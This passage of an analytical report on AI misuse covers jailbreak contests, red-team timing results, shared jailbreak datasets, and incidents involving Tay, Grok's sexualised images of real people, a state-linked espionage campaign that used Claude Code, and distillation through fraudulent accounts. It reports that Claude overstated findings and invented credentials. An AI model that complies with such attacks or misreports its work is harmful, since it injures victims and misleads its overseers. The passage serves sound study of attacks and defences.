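Half the participants could use ChatGPT to help them write their prompts. They did not do significantly better than the rest, and Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't need such help to succeed. With only 46 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers then had an automated system revise 766 of the participants' failed prompts up to 100 times each, and 729 eventually worked. Many of the prompts may therefore have failed because people gave up too early.

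A third of the participants said they were astonished that a seemingly secure system could be manipulated like this. The participants' success does not mean that a novice could get help with a biological weapon today, because most people could write a fake news story themselves and providers guard against it far less heavily. The researchers had also explained jailbreaks to everyone beforehand, so these novices knew a little more than someone who meets an unexpected refusal at home.

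### Open trials and prize contests

Experiments with paid volunteers tend to be small. Companies have tested their defences against larger and more skilled groups by offering prizes. Anthropic tried out its constitutional classifiers first with invited testers and then with the public. The security firm Gray Swan hosts open online contests sponsored by AI companies and the British government. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a contest held in spring 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports those of a later one.

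| Trial | Participants | Effort | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's invited trial, before February 2025 | 183 active testers | Over 3,000 hours in two months | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public test, 3–10 February 2025 | 13,960 users | Over 800,000 chats | 339 people passed at least one of eight questions; 4 passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan's agent contest, 8 March–6 April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 |
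| Gray Swan's hidden-instruction contest | 464 | 271,588 chats | 8,648 |

The invited testers could win up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, but nobody found one. Anthropic admits that the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. The public then tried to get a more practical version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people or teams did on the sixth and seventh days.

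It is hard to tell how much the prizes contributed to this. Anthropic offered none until the third day, when it promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid out $55,000. The money may have attracted better jailbreakers or kept them working, but they also had most of a week to study a defence that Anthropic deliberately left unchanged, and there was no comparison group without a prize. The effect of the number of participants is also unclear. The public test had about 76 times as many participants as the invited one and, unlike it, produced a universal jailbreak, but the classifiers and questions had also changed.

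Participants in the public test contributed unevenly. The 339 who passed at least one question made about 900 chats each, while everyone else averaged about 40. Those 339 were 2.4% of the 13,960 participants but made more than a third of the chats. The comparison is slightly circular, since people who make progress have more reason to continue, but most participants evidently lost interest quickly.

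Anthropic argues that its test was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who wanted to make a chemical weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. In normal use, Anthropic could also investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers, and fix weaknesses once it knew of them. These points are fair, but real attackers do not have to finish within a week and can keep what they find to themselves.

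The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the invited trial had counted only universal jailbreaks, and wrote on his blog that getting answers to some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. An attacker may need only one answer. By that standard, the number of people who passed at least one question, 339, is more informative than the single universal jailbreak, although the first question was about precautions and was presumably among the less dangerous.

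TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reported that other critics complained the company was getting volunteers to do its security work. Some of the most experienced people may stay away for reasons like this, as Pliny did, so a system that nobody breaks in a contest has not necessarily faced the strongest attackers.

Gray Swan's spring contest tested agents by giving 22 leading models simulated tools and a set of rules. Entrants tried to make the models break those rules in 44 scenarios, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records, without knowing which model they were attacking. They got every model to break its rules, and got at least one violation of every kind the organisers were looking for. The prize fund was $171,800, or less than $3 for each success. Some prizes rewarded the number of successes and the speed of finding them, so entrants had good reason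 to reuse a trick that worked on one agent against all the others.

About one attempt in 29 succeeded, over 3,000 times the rate of one in 100,000 assumed earlier for a public chatbot. Anthropic's test produced one universal jailbreak in more than 800,000 chats. Entrants in the two trials had very different goals and faced different defences, so the chance of success, *p*, has no single value. An estimate from one contest could be wrong by a factor of many thousands for another system or kind of request.

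In the spring contest, entrants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in material that the agent read, but in only 5.7% when they typed to it directly. An operator who limits who can type to an agent, but still lets it read outside documents, therefore blocks the less successful kind of attack. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often had similar weaknesses. When the researchers tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest, most of the models broke nearly all of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. This transfer between models supports the earlier suggestion that an attacker could practise on a public model before trying a private one.

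The later contest was only about hidden instructions. Its 464 entrants succeeded in 3.2% of chats with 13 newer models. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 27.1%, because the scenarios were different and the researchers removed duplicate attacks before counting. The contest confirmed that a few hundred people can find thousands of working attacks in a couple of weeks.

These contests have become routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's hidden-instruction contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes, this time targeting agent software already in use. The interviewee who hoped in 2022 that someone would pay him to break language models would now have regular opportunities. The contests may draw some skilled people away from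 unauthorised probing, but they also train more people in the same skills, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

### How long experts need

Another way to measure a defence is by how long an expert takes to break it. The UK AI Security Institute's testers needed ten minutes to jailbreak one system and seven hours to jailbreak another. The second took roughly forty times as long and required a new attack, but still less than a working day. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, and the answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

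It took participants in Anthropic's public test more than 10,000 combined hours to produce one universal jailbreak. The contrast suggests that time spent by a crowd can't replace time spent by a specialist, though the systems and the standards of success may have differed.

The improvement is also uneven. According to the institute, basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some very recent systems, and the same model could take far longer to break on biological misuse than on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably safer. When the institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from Gray Swan's spring contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into them. These findings come from its *Frontier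 AI Trends report factsheet* (December 2025) and cover models released up to that October, so the time needed to break current systems may be quite different.

The institute adds that access without some of the usual safeguards can create further weaknesses. Trusted-access customers may have this kind of access, so an expert with a stolen login might need much less than seven hours. A contest also cannot show how much the fear of losing a job deters a customer's own staff, because everyone who enters has permission to attack.

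## What conversation records and collected prompts show

People who enter a contest or answer a survey know that researchers are interested in rule-breaking. Researchers have also studied what people do on their own initiative, by collecting jailbreaks posted online and analysing logs of chatbot conversations. Two well-known data sets, gathered between December 2022 and April 2024, record how people treated early public chatbots. The more recent evidence is mostly totals published by providers, along with figures from a British government trial.

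### Jailbreaks that people shared online

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that collect prompts, and two existing data sets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (9%) were jailbreaks, according to the people and sites that shared them. As a check, three people independently classified 400 of the prompts and agreed with each other almost perfectly.

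Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those did so only once, so most contributors of jailbreaks were probably amateurs. However, the users of 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine per account. The most active user posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

A small number of people may write the jailbreak prompts that many others use. Reddit's forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks had about 13,500 members, but the researchers collected prompts from only 183 accounts there, or about one for every 74 members. Some of the other members presumably copied prompts they read there, though the data can't show how many.

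Until August 2023, most jailbreaks were shared on Reddit and Discord, but from September more than 75% appeared on prompt-sharing websites such as FlowGPT. Some users of these sites offered a model with a jailbreak already applied as a service, so visitors didn't have to write or paste one themselves.

To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly. One group of similar prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. This is some evidence that people keep jailbreaks private so that they work for longer, which means a collection from public sources will miss some of them.

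Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similarly worded prompts. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. These smaller families circulated for 42 days on average and were each shared by an average of two accounts. The larger families circulated for 208 days on average and were each shared by an average of 24 accounts. The enthusiasts interviewed in the winter of 2022–23 had seen attacks stop working from one week to the next, but a family can keep circulating after individual prompts stop working if people keep posting new variants.

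A prompt can also stay in circulation after it stops working. In a test of 55 of the prompts, five worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 70% of the tested prompts worked less than 10% of the time, but the most effective ones still worked nearly half the time.

FlowGPT requires people to name the model each prompt is for. About 90% of its jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT, and fewer than 3% were for GPT-4, which OpenAI offered mainly to paying customers. This fits the argument that attackers favour widely used systems, but they may also have chosen GPT-3.5 because it was free.

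### A million conversations with a free chatbot

A collection of prompts does not show how many people used them. Researchers need conversation logs to find that out, but commercial providers rarely publish them. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected their own logs by offering free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. From April 2023 to the end of April 2024, anyone could use their two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, without opening an account. Users had to agree to publication twice before they could start. The data set has just over a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, which the researchers use as an estimate of the number of users.

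They then ran two toxicity filters over the conversations. Detoxify, an open-source filter, flagged 8.12% of users' messages, and OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6.05%. Both flagged the same 3.73% of messages, and at least one flagged 10.46%, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged messages were flagged by only one filter. When the researchers checked messages that only one filter had flagged, they found that most were toxic. The filters therefore seem to disagree more because each misses toxic messages than because of false positives.

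Of the messages that OpenAI's filter flagged, 88.5% were sexual. A breakdown in the paper's appendix implies a share closer to 98%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but sexual messages were the large majority by either figure.

Many users pasted jailbreaks word for word from the internet. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times. Between 531 and 1,297 users (at most 0.6% of all users) pasted at least one of them, depending on how many people used more than one. In the British survey, about a quarter of regular chatbot users said they had tried to get past a refusal. The two figures are compatible because pasting a jailbreak is probably much less common than arguing with a chatbot, and someone who rewords a refused request leaves no known jailbreak in the log.

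Users who pasted jailbreaks often used them repeatedly. The most common one appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 times each. Three of the seven jailbreaks have names that refer to erotica or adult content, and these three account for about two-thirds of all uses.

The seven jailbreaks worked between 16% and 71% of the time, and the most widely used one worked least often. Zhao and colleagues counted a success whenever a toxicity filter flagged the chatbot's answer, but such a filter may well miss calmly worded instructions for a crime. The success rates are therefore most reliable for sexual and abusive content.

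### Why these rates do not carry over to commercial services

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a service that requires registration. People had also posted links to the chatbots on several Reddit forums, so members of those forums may be overrepresented. But anyone planning a serious crime had good reason to avoid a chatbot that publishes its users' conversations. WildChat may therefore overstate how much of ordinary chatbot use is sexual and understate how much is criminal.

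The share of messages that a filter flags can depend heavily on how researchers obtain the conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat, nearly 40 times the 0.16% it flagged in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had chosen to share. Neither figure is a good estimate for ChatGPT.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) reanalysed 777,453 English conversations from April to August 2023, taken from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models. OpenAI's filter had flagged 3.65% of users' messages, and had flagged 2.58% of all messages as sexual. The researchers also searched for phrases typical of jailbreaks and found them in 0.43% of messages, or about 0.35% after adjusting for false matches. They warn that these rates describe people who came to test and compare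 models, not chatbot users in general.

Copying was common in these conversations too. The 6,403 messages with jailbreak phrases contained only 2,199 different texts, so each text appeared about three times on average, compared with 120 uses per prompt in the earlier example.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the first messages people sent to 24 models. The share that OpenAI's filter flagged as harassment or hate differed by a factor of 15 between models, even after the researchers removed duplicates. The models had not yet replied, so their answers could not have provoked these messages. Either different models attracted different people, or people adjusted their requests to what they expected a model to tolerate. This is a good reason not to assume that two chatbots have the same share of probers.

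Jailbreak phrases were concentrated in people's first messages, while insults and threats became more common as conversations went on. Many of the people who used familiar jailbreaks had apparently decided to do so before they started. But the search would have missed most people who began with a plain request and reworded it after a refusal, because they did not need the familiar phrases.

Flagged text is also not always an attempt to break a rule. OpenAI's current policy has no general ban on sexually explicit text, so many of the messages its filter flagged in WildChat might be allowed on ChatGPT today. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, found highly harmful content in 26.78% of dialogues, using a measure that covers sexual content as well as harassment, violence and self-harm. Users usually introduced this content, and the chatbots went along with it in 45–70%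 of cases. Some of these users may have been using the chatbot for romance or sexual role-play, as its provider intended.

Treating toxicity as a sign of jailbreaking can therefore give misleading results. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) combined 2.2 million conversations and classed a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's text scored above a toxicity threshold. This rule counts an obscene joke that the chatbot joins in with as a jailbreak, but excludes a polite request that gets help with a poison. The researchers read samples from three of their collections and found that most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts but other uses, such as general knowledge questions and tests of what the chatbot could do.

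### Attempts to misuse public-service and school chatbots

The British government's GOV.UK Chat answers questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. Its developers recorded 508 attempts to jailbreak it during two pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The first pilot had 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions, and the second had 641 users, who asked 2,670. The attempts were equal to about 1.9% of questions and came from at most 4.7% of users, fewer if some people tried repeatedly.

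This is about five times the rate of jailbreak phrases in the Chatbot Arena data, though the two studies counted different things. It is also surprisingly high for a chatbot that answers only from government guidance, since most users seem to have little to gain from a successful jailbreak apart from amusement or a screenshot. According to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the pilot that began that November sought people who relied on GOV.UK to run a business, rather than a random selection of internet users. If the participants' behaviour is typical, inviting users does not by itself end casual probing.

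The Government Digital Service reports that its safeguards stopped all 508 attempts. But if those safeguards also produced the count, any attempt they failed to detect would be missing from it.

School chatbots have a narrower group of users, some of whom also probe for prohibited behaviour. *MinorBench* (2025) examined 282 prompts from one science class and 26,525 from a chatbot that several teachers used. There were many questions about sex, though some of these were ordinary requests for information. Other questions were about illegal acts, from pickpocketing a teacher to building a bomb. The paper does not calculate rates, and the logs did not identify pupils, so a handful of children could have written most of these prompts.

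### Banned accounts and reports of child abuse material

Providers can see far more misuse than outside researchers can, but they mostly publish totals. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. It reported 690,000 bans for the next six months and, in its January update, 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In July it reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

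Most of these bans may be unrelated to probing. Anthropic's first report mentioned only violations of its usage policy, but the latest total also includes people who broke its terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported country. This last group is probably large, since unauthorised resale and use from unsupported countries brought in 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, a Russian trade-press article that relies on another newspaper's analysis of company documents.

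The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the amount of misuse. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had identified more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts that rival developers had used to copy Claude's abilities between May and July 2026. These accounts produced over 151 million exchanges, an average of about 43,000 each. Nobody outside the company can calculate what share of users it bans, because one person can open many accounts and Anthropic does not publish a total number of users alongside its bans.

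Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistaken. In the first half of 2026, 398,000 people appealed and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals, up from 3% in the previous six months. The total number of mistaken bans would be 42,000 if everyone who was wrongly banned appealed and won, and about 1.2 million if mistakes were equally common among people who did not appeal. The true number is probably in between, because innocent customers have more reason to appeal.

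Providers also report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes reports to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. It recorded 75,027 a year earlier, and the news site TechStory gives a figure of 947 for the first half of 2024. More users, new features and better detection could each account for part of the increase.

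The number of these reports does not show how many people tried to make a chatbot produce such material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* explains that the company sometimes files several reports about the same user or image, and that it reports uploads as well as requests. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and 84% of them came from comparing uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Possessing such an image is a serious crime, but a person who uploads one is not necessarily asking the model for anything forbidden.

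| Source and period | What it counts | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, December 2022–December 2023 | Shared prompts that were jailbreaks | 1,405 (9.3%) | 15,140 prompts |
| Zhao and colleagues, April 2023–April 2024 | Messages flagged by OpenAI's filter | About 160,000 (6.05%) | 2.6 million user messages |
| Zhao and colleagues, same period | Users who pasted one of seven known jailbreaks | 531 to 1,297 (0.3–0.6%) | 204,736 internet addresses |
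| Zeng and colleagues, April–August 2023 | Messages flagged by OpenAI's filter | About 55,000 (3.65%) | 1.5 million user messages |
| Zeng and colleagues, same period | Messages with jailbreak phrases | 6,403 (0.43%) | 1.5 million user messages |
| Government Digital Service, two pilots | Attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat | 508 (1.9%) | 26,508 questions from 10,777 users |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Banned accounts, for any violation | 11.4 million | No total given |
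| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Reports of child sexual abuse or exploitation | 15,079 | No total given |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Reports of child sexual abuse or exploitation | 126,597 | No total given |

### How much is sexual, playful or aimed at mass harm

Sexual content made up at least 88% of what OpenAI's filter flagged in WildChat and about 71% in the Chatbot Arena data. Much of the rest was provocation. Zeng and colleagues had an AI model classify 223 messages that the filter had flagged as harassment or hate but that contained none of the hostile phrases on their own list. The model classed only 8% as attacks on the chatbot. Most of the others asked the chatbot to say something offensive, such as a racist joke.

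Play and testing are also prominent in conversations that people choose to share. For *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) compiled 609 prompts from conversations with a social chatbot that its users had posted on a Korean forum. Some users were testing the chatbot or treating it as a game, and others tried to start sexual conversations or to "tame" it. The researchers selected conversations that contained jailbreak attempts, so the collection can't show how common such attempts are.

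Very little in these logs concerns weapons or other means of mass harm, but the toxicity filters were not designed to detect such requests. The WildChat analysis has categories for sexual content, violence, threats, insults, hate and self-harm, and none for weapons development, hacking or fraud. It would therefore almost certainly have counted few mass-harm requests, whatever people had asked.

Anthropic's weapons classifiers provide better evidence. The newer version flagged one exchange in 2,000 in the company's real traffic, including false positives. In WildChat, OpenAI's filter flagged sexual content in about one message in 19. The two services had different users and the filters count different things, but those differences probably don't explain all of the hundredfold gap.

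Investigations of organised misuse have also found small numbers of cases. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, reported that OpenAI had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and covert propaganda campaigns. Each network may have many accounts, and the total includes only the networks that OpenAI found and chose to report.

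Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) likewise cautions that its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes seven areas of misuse in the report, only one of which is biological. The main example in that area is a blocked request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus spread more easily. The cases show that some people make such requests, but they can't show how many because they were chosen for being notable.

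### Intent, and misuse that no filter flags

A log records what someone typed, but not why. The pupil who asked how to build a bomb may have been showing off to a friend, and the grant application could have led to better vaccines. Anthropic was suspicious of the application partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. Researchers who study anonymous logs have no such information about users and cannot ask them what they intended.

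Filters also miss politely worded misuse. A toxicity filter will let through the café owner's request for twenty fake reviews, or a fraudster's request for a convincing letter from a bank, because neither contains anything sexual, violent or insulting. Providers can build filters for particular violations, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a set of classifiers that each target a specific type. But a violation that has no classifier may never appear in the totals.

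These people don't always need a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues first asked several models questions from 13 forbidden areas without using jailbreaks, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of them. A search for jailbreaks would have missed all of these answers, though many were fairly harmless because the areas included legal and financial advice.

Researchers have done little to measure how much their methods miss. Zeng and colleagues checked 29 messages that neither OpenAI's filter nor their own list of phrases had flagged, and found that four met the study's definition of mistreatment, which includes hostility and coercion. If that proportion held for all unflagged messages, the missed cases would outnumber the flagged ones by more than two to one. A sample of 29 is far too small to establish this, but it is enough to show that a low flag rate is not reliable evidence of good behaviour.

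Misuse is harder to identify from the records of a restricted system, where the most serious cases may look like ordinary work. An employee who plans to sell confidential information might ask the company's assistant to summarise a contract she is entitled to read. Someone using a colleague's stolen login could make the same request, and it would appear in the log under the colleague's name.

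## Reported misuse of systems open to everyone

Reports of individual incidents can include some details missing from conversation logs, such as who was responsible, what they wanted and who was harmed. In four well-known cases, public access to the system gave people an audience, a free tool, a way to hide, or a supply of fraudulent accounts.

### Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman, on 23 March 2016. Tay replied to people who tweeted at it, and its replies drew on its earlier exchanges with users. Some people began sending it racist and sexist messages, and Tay was soon posting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute, too fast for staff to read each post before it went out.

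Many of the worst posts only echoed users, who could tell Tay to repeat what they typed. Tay generated others itself, including a denial of the Holocaust when someone asked whether it had happened. Microsoft had evidently foreseen some trouble, because Tay gave stock answers about a few sensitive subjects, such as police killings. But stock answers cover only the subjects chosen in advance, and a crowd can quickly find one that was left out.

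A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The company's later apology referred to "a subset of people", so the number involved is unknown. "Coordinated" may also be too strong, because Tay's replies were public and users could copy what had worked for others without planning together. These users had nothing obvious to gain except amusement and the attention of other users, two of the motives that Inie and colleagues later heard from people who attacked language models.

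Microsoft already had a similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, which had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. According to a Santa Clara University essay on the two chatbots, people often turned to Xiaoice when they had a broken heart or had lost a job. A large number of users is therefore not enough to cause what happened to Tay. But the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Xiaoice's users mostly messaged it on their phones, where nobody else would see a provocation, and Chinese internet users also take a greater legal risk if they spread political abuse.

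### Grok's images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late 2025 anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph, mention Grok's public account and ask for an altered version, which Grok would post in the same conversation. During December more and more users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. The requests multiplied after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

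Users did not need a jailbreak because Grok carried out simple, openly worded requests, as the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics points out in its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). It did so even though X claimed to have "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. When almost every attempt succeeds, the number of successes depends only on how many people ask and how often. Each public reply also showed other users that the request worked and how to word it.

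For *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, and found that 8,500 different users had asked for them. Only 6% showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Replies that mentioned Grok, for any purpose, were nearly always to somebody else's post. Among the minority of users requesting images whose profiles showed a face or a first name, about 83% appeared to be male.

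Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who studies deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), also counted the images, analysing a day's output for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, each made separate estimates.

| Who counted | What they examined | How they classified it | Sexualised or minimally dressed |
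|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December–1 January | An AI model looked for people in underwear, bikinis or similar; a manual check of 100 images agreed | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours of images in early January | A program that detects nudity and undress | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | One AI model found women, another judged whether the image was sexual, and people checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days (about 8,300 an hour) |
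| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 images from 11 days, starting on 29 December | AI-assisted; included people in sexual positions, underwear or swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days (about 11,400 an hour) |

The estimates are reasonably close, given how differently the researchers defined what they counted. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children. The centre also did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so its total presumably includes some consensual edits.

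The centre's estimate for children is less certain. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and age is hard to judge from an artificial image. In his own sample, Bouchaud found 30 images of young women or girls wearing very little, some of them apparently very young.

Early reports gave little idea of the scale. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated material, estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator. Oh's rate a few days later was more than 100 times as high. A surge in requests between the two estimates explains part of the difference, but Copyleaks also counted only the images it had observed and called its estimate conservative.

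### Before and after the paywall

On the night of 8–9 January, X limited the Grok account's image replies to paying subscribers, a change that Nolan (2026) attributed in Fortune to widespread condemnation. Subscriptions started at $8 a month. The restriction was only partial, because nobody checked subscribers' identities and it covered just one way of reaching Grok. According to CNN (2026), anyone could still use an "edit image" button on X, and Grok's website and app still made images for free.

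Before the paywall, Oh downloaded every image that the account posted during one hour each day. She found 6,659 sexualised images in an hour on Monday 5 January and 7,751 on the Wednesday, according to NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash*. After the paywall, she counted roughly 1,500 an hour, according to a short news summary, The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, which gives neither a date nor a method. If that figure is right, the number fell by about four-fifths.

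This is almost exactly what would happen if non-paying users stopped and subscribers carried on as before. AI Forensics found that verified accounts, most of which belong to paying subscribers, produced 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. A 22% share of Oh's earlier hourly counts would have been about 1,500 to 1,700 images. It seems that few people subscribed to keep making the images, and that existing subscribers didn't mind X having their payment details.

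The close match could be a coincidence, because the 22% refers to all images and X may have changed Grok's refusals at the same time. NBC News reviewed the account's replies on the Friday morning and found that Grok had largely stopped sexualising identifiable people. WIRED found the same day that people were still using Grok to undress women, as it reported in *X Didn’t Fix Grok's ‘Undressing’ Problem*.

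The paywall probably did not change what people asked for. Sexualised images still made up about 60% of the account's public output afterwards, according to the Gentle Light, compared with the 65% that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found before. But a few days later, on 13–14 January, AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of images, down from about half, and attributed the fall to new safeguards. X then announced that nobody could use the account to put real people into revealing clothes. DW reported that the ban also covered paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after this, but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

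These counts cover only what Grok posted in public, so they do not measure how much of the abuse moved elsewhere. AI Forensics reported that people were making much more explicit images on Grok's website and app, where users could keep the results private, and that Grok could still produce sexualised images on 20 January. By 19 March xAI had limited image generation on the website and app to subscribers as well, but there seem to be no comparable counts from before and after that change.

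The domestic abuse charity Refuge expected the paywall to reduce the volume only marginally. It accepted that payment might make users easier to trace, but found little comfort in this because so few cases of intimate image abuse end in a conviction. The reduction was much larger than Refuge expected, according to Oh's figures, but the remaining 1,500 an hour still amounts to 36,000 a day. By comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos in total at its peak in 2023.

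Regulators had begun to act before the paywall, which did not satisfy them. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, questioned X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether the company had protected British users from illegal content, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, and in severe cases a court can block the service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its case in October.

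According to AI Forensics, the European response had a weakness because the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applied to X but not to Grok's website and app. Pressure under that law could therefore curb misuse through the public account while the same capability remained available in private.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software. Two months later it attributed the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people had to step in at only four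 to six points in each campaign.

Claude Code was a commercial product, so the group didn't have to steal a model or bribe anyone to use it. The group could work among a very large number of legitimate customers, including security professionals who make similar requests to test their own companies' defences. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but a ban on customers from one country is much easier to evade than a check on each customer.

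The group was conspicuous because of its speed. At its peak it made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human could do by hand. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and warning the organisations affected. An attacker working more slowly might have been much harder to tell apart from other customers, so this case can't show how reliably a provider detects espionage.

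Several security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised the company for not publishing any technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could use to look for the same group. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders could not check with them. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

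Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. So even if Claude did 80–90% of the work, it did not necessarily produce 80–90% of the useful results. The doubts mostly concern how much Claude contributed and how new the campaign was. They do little to weaken the simpler claim that a capable group chose a commercial AI system and used it for some time before the provider noticed.

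### Copying a model through fraudulent accounts

Developers often train a model on the answers of a more capable one, a technique called *distillation*. It is a normal way to make a smaller, cheaper version of one's own model, but Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude's answers to build competing models. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of doing so, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

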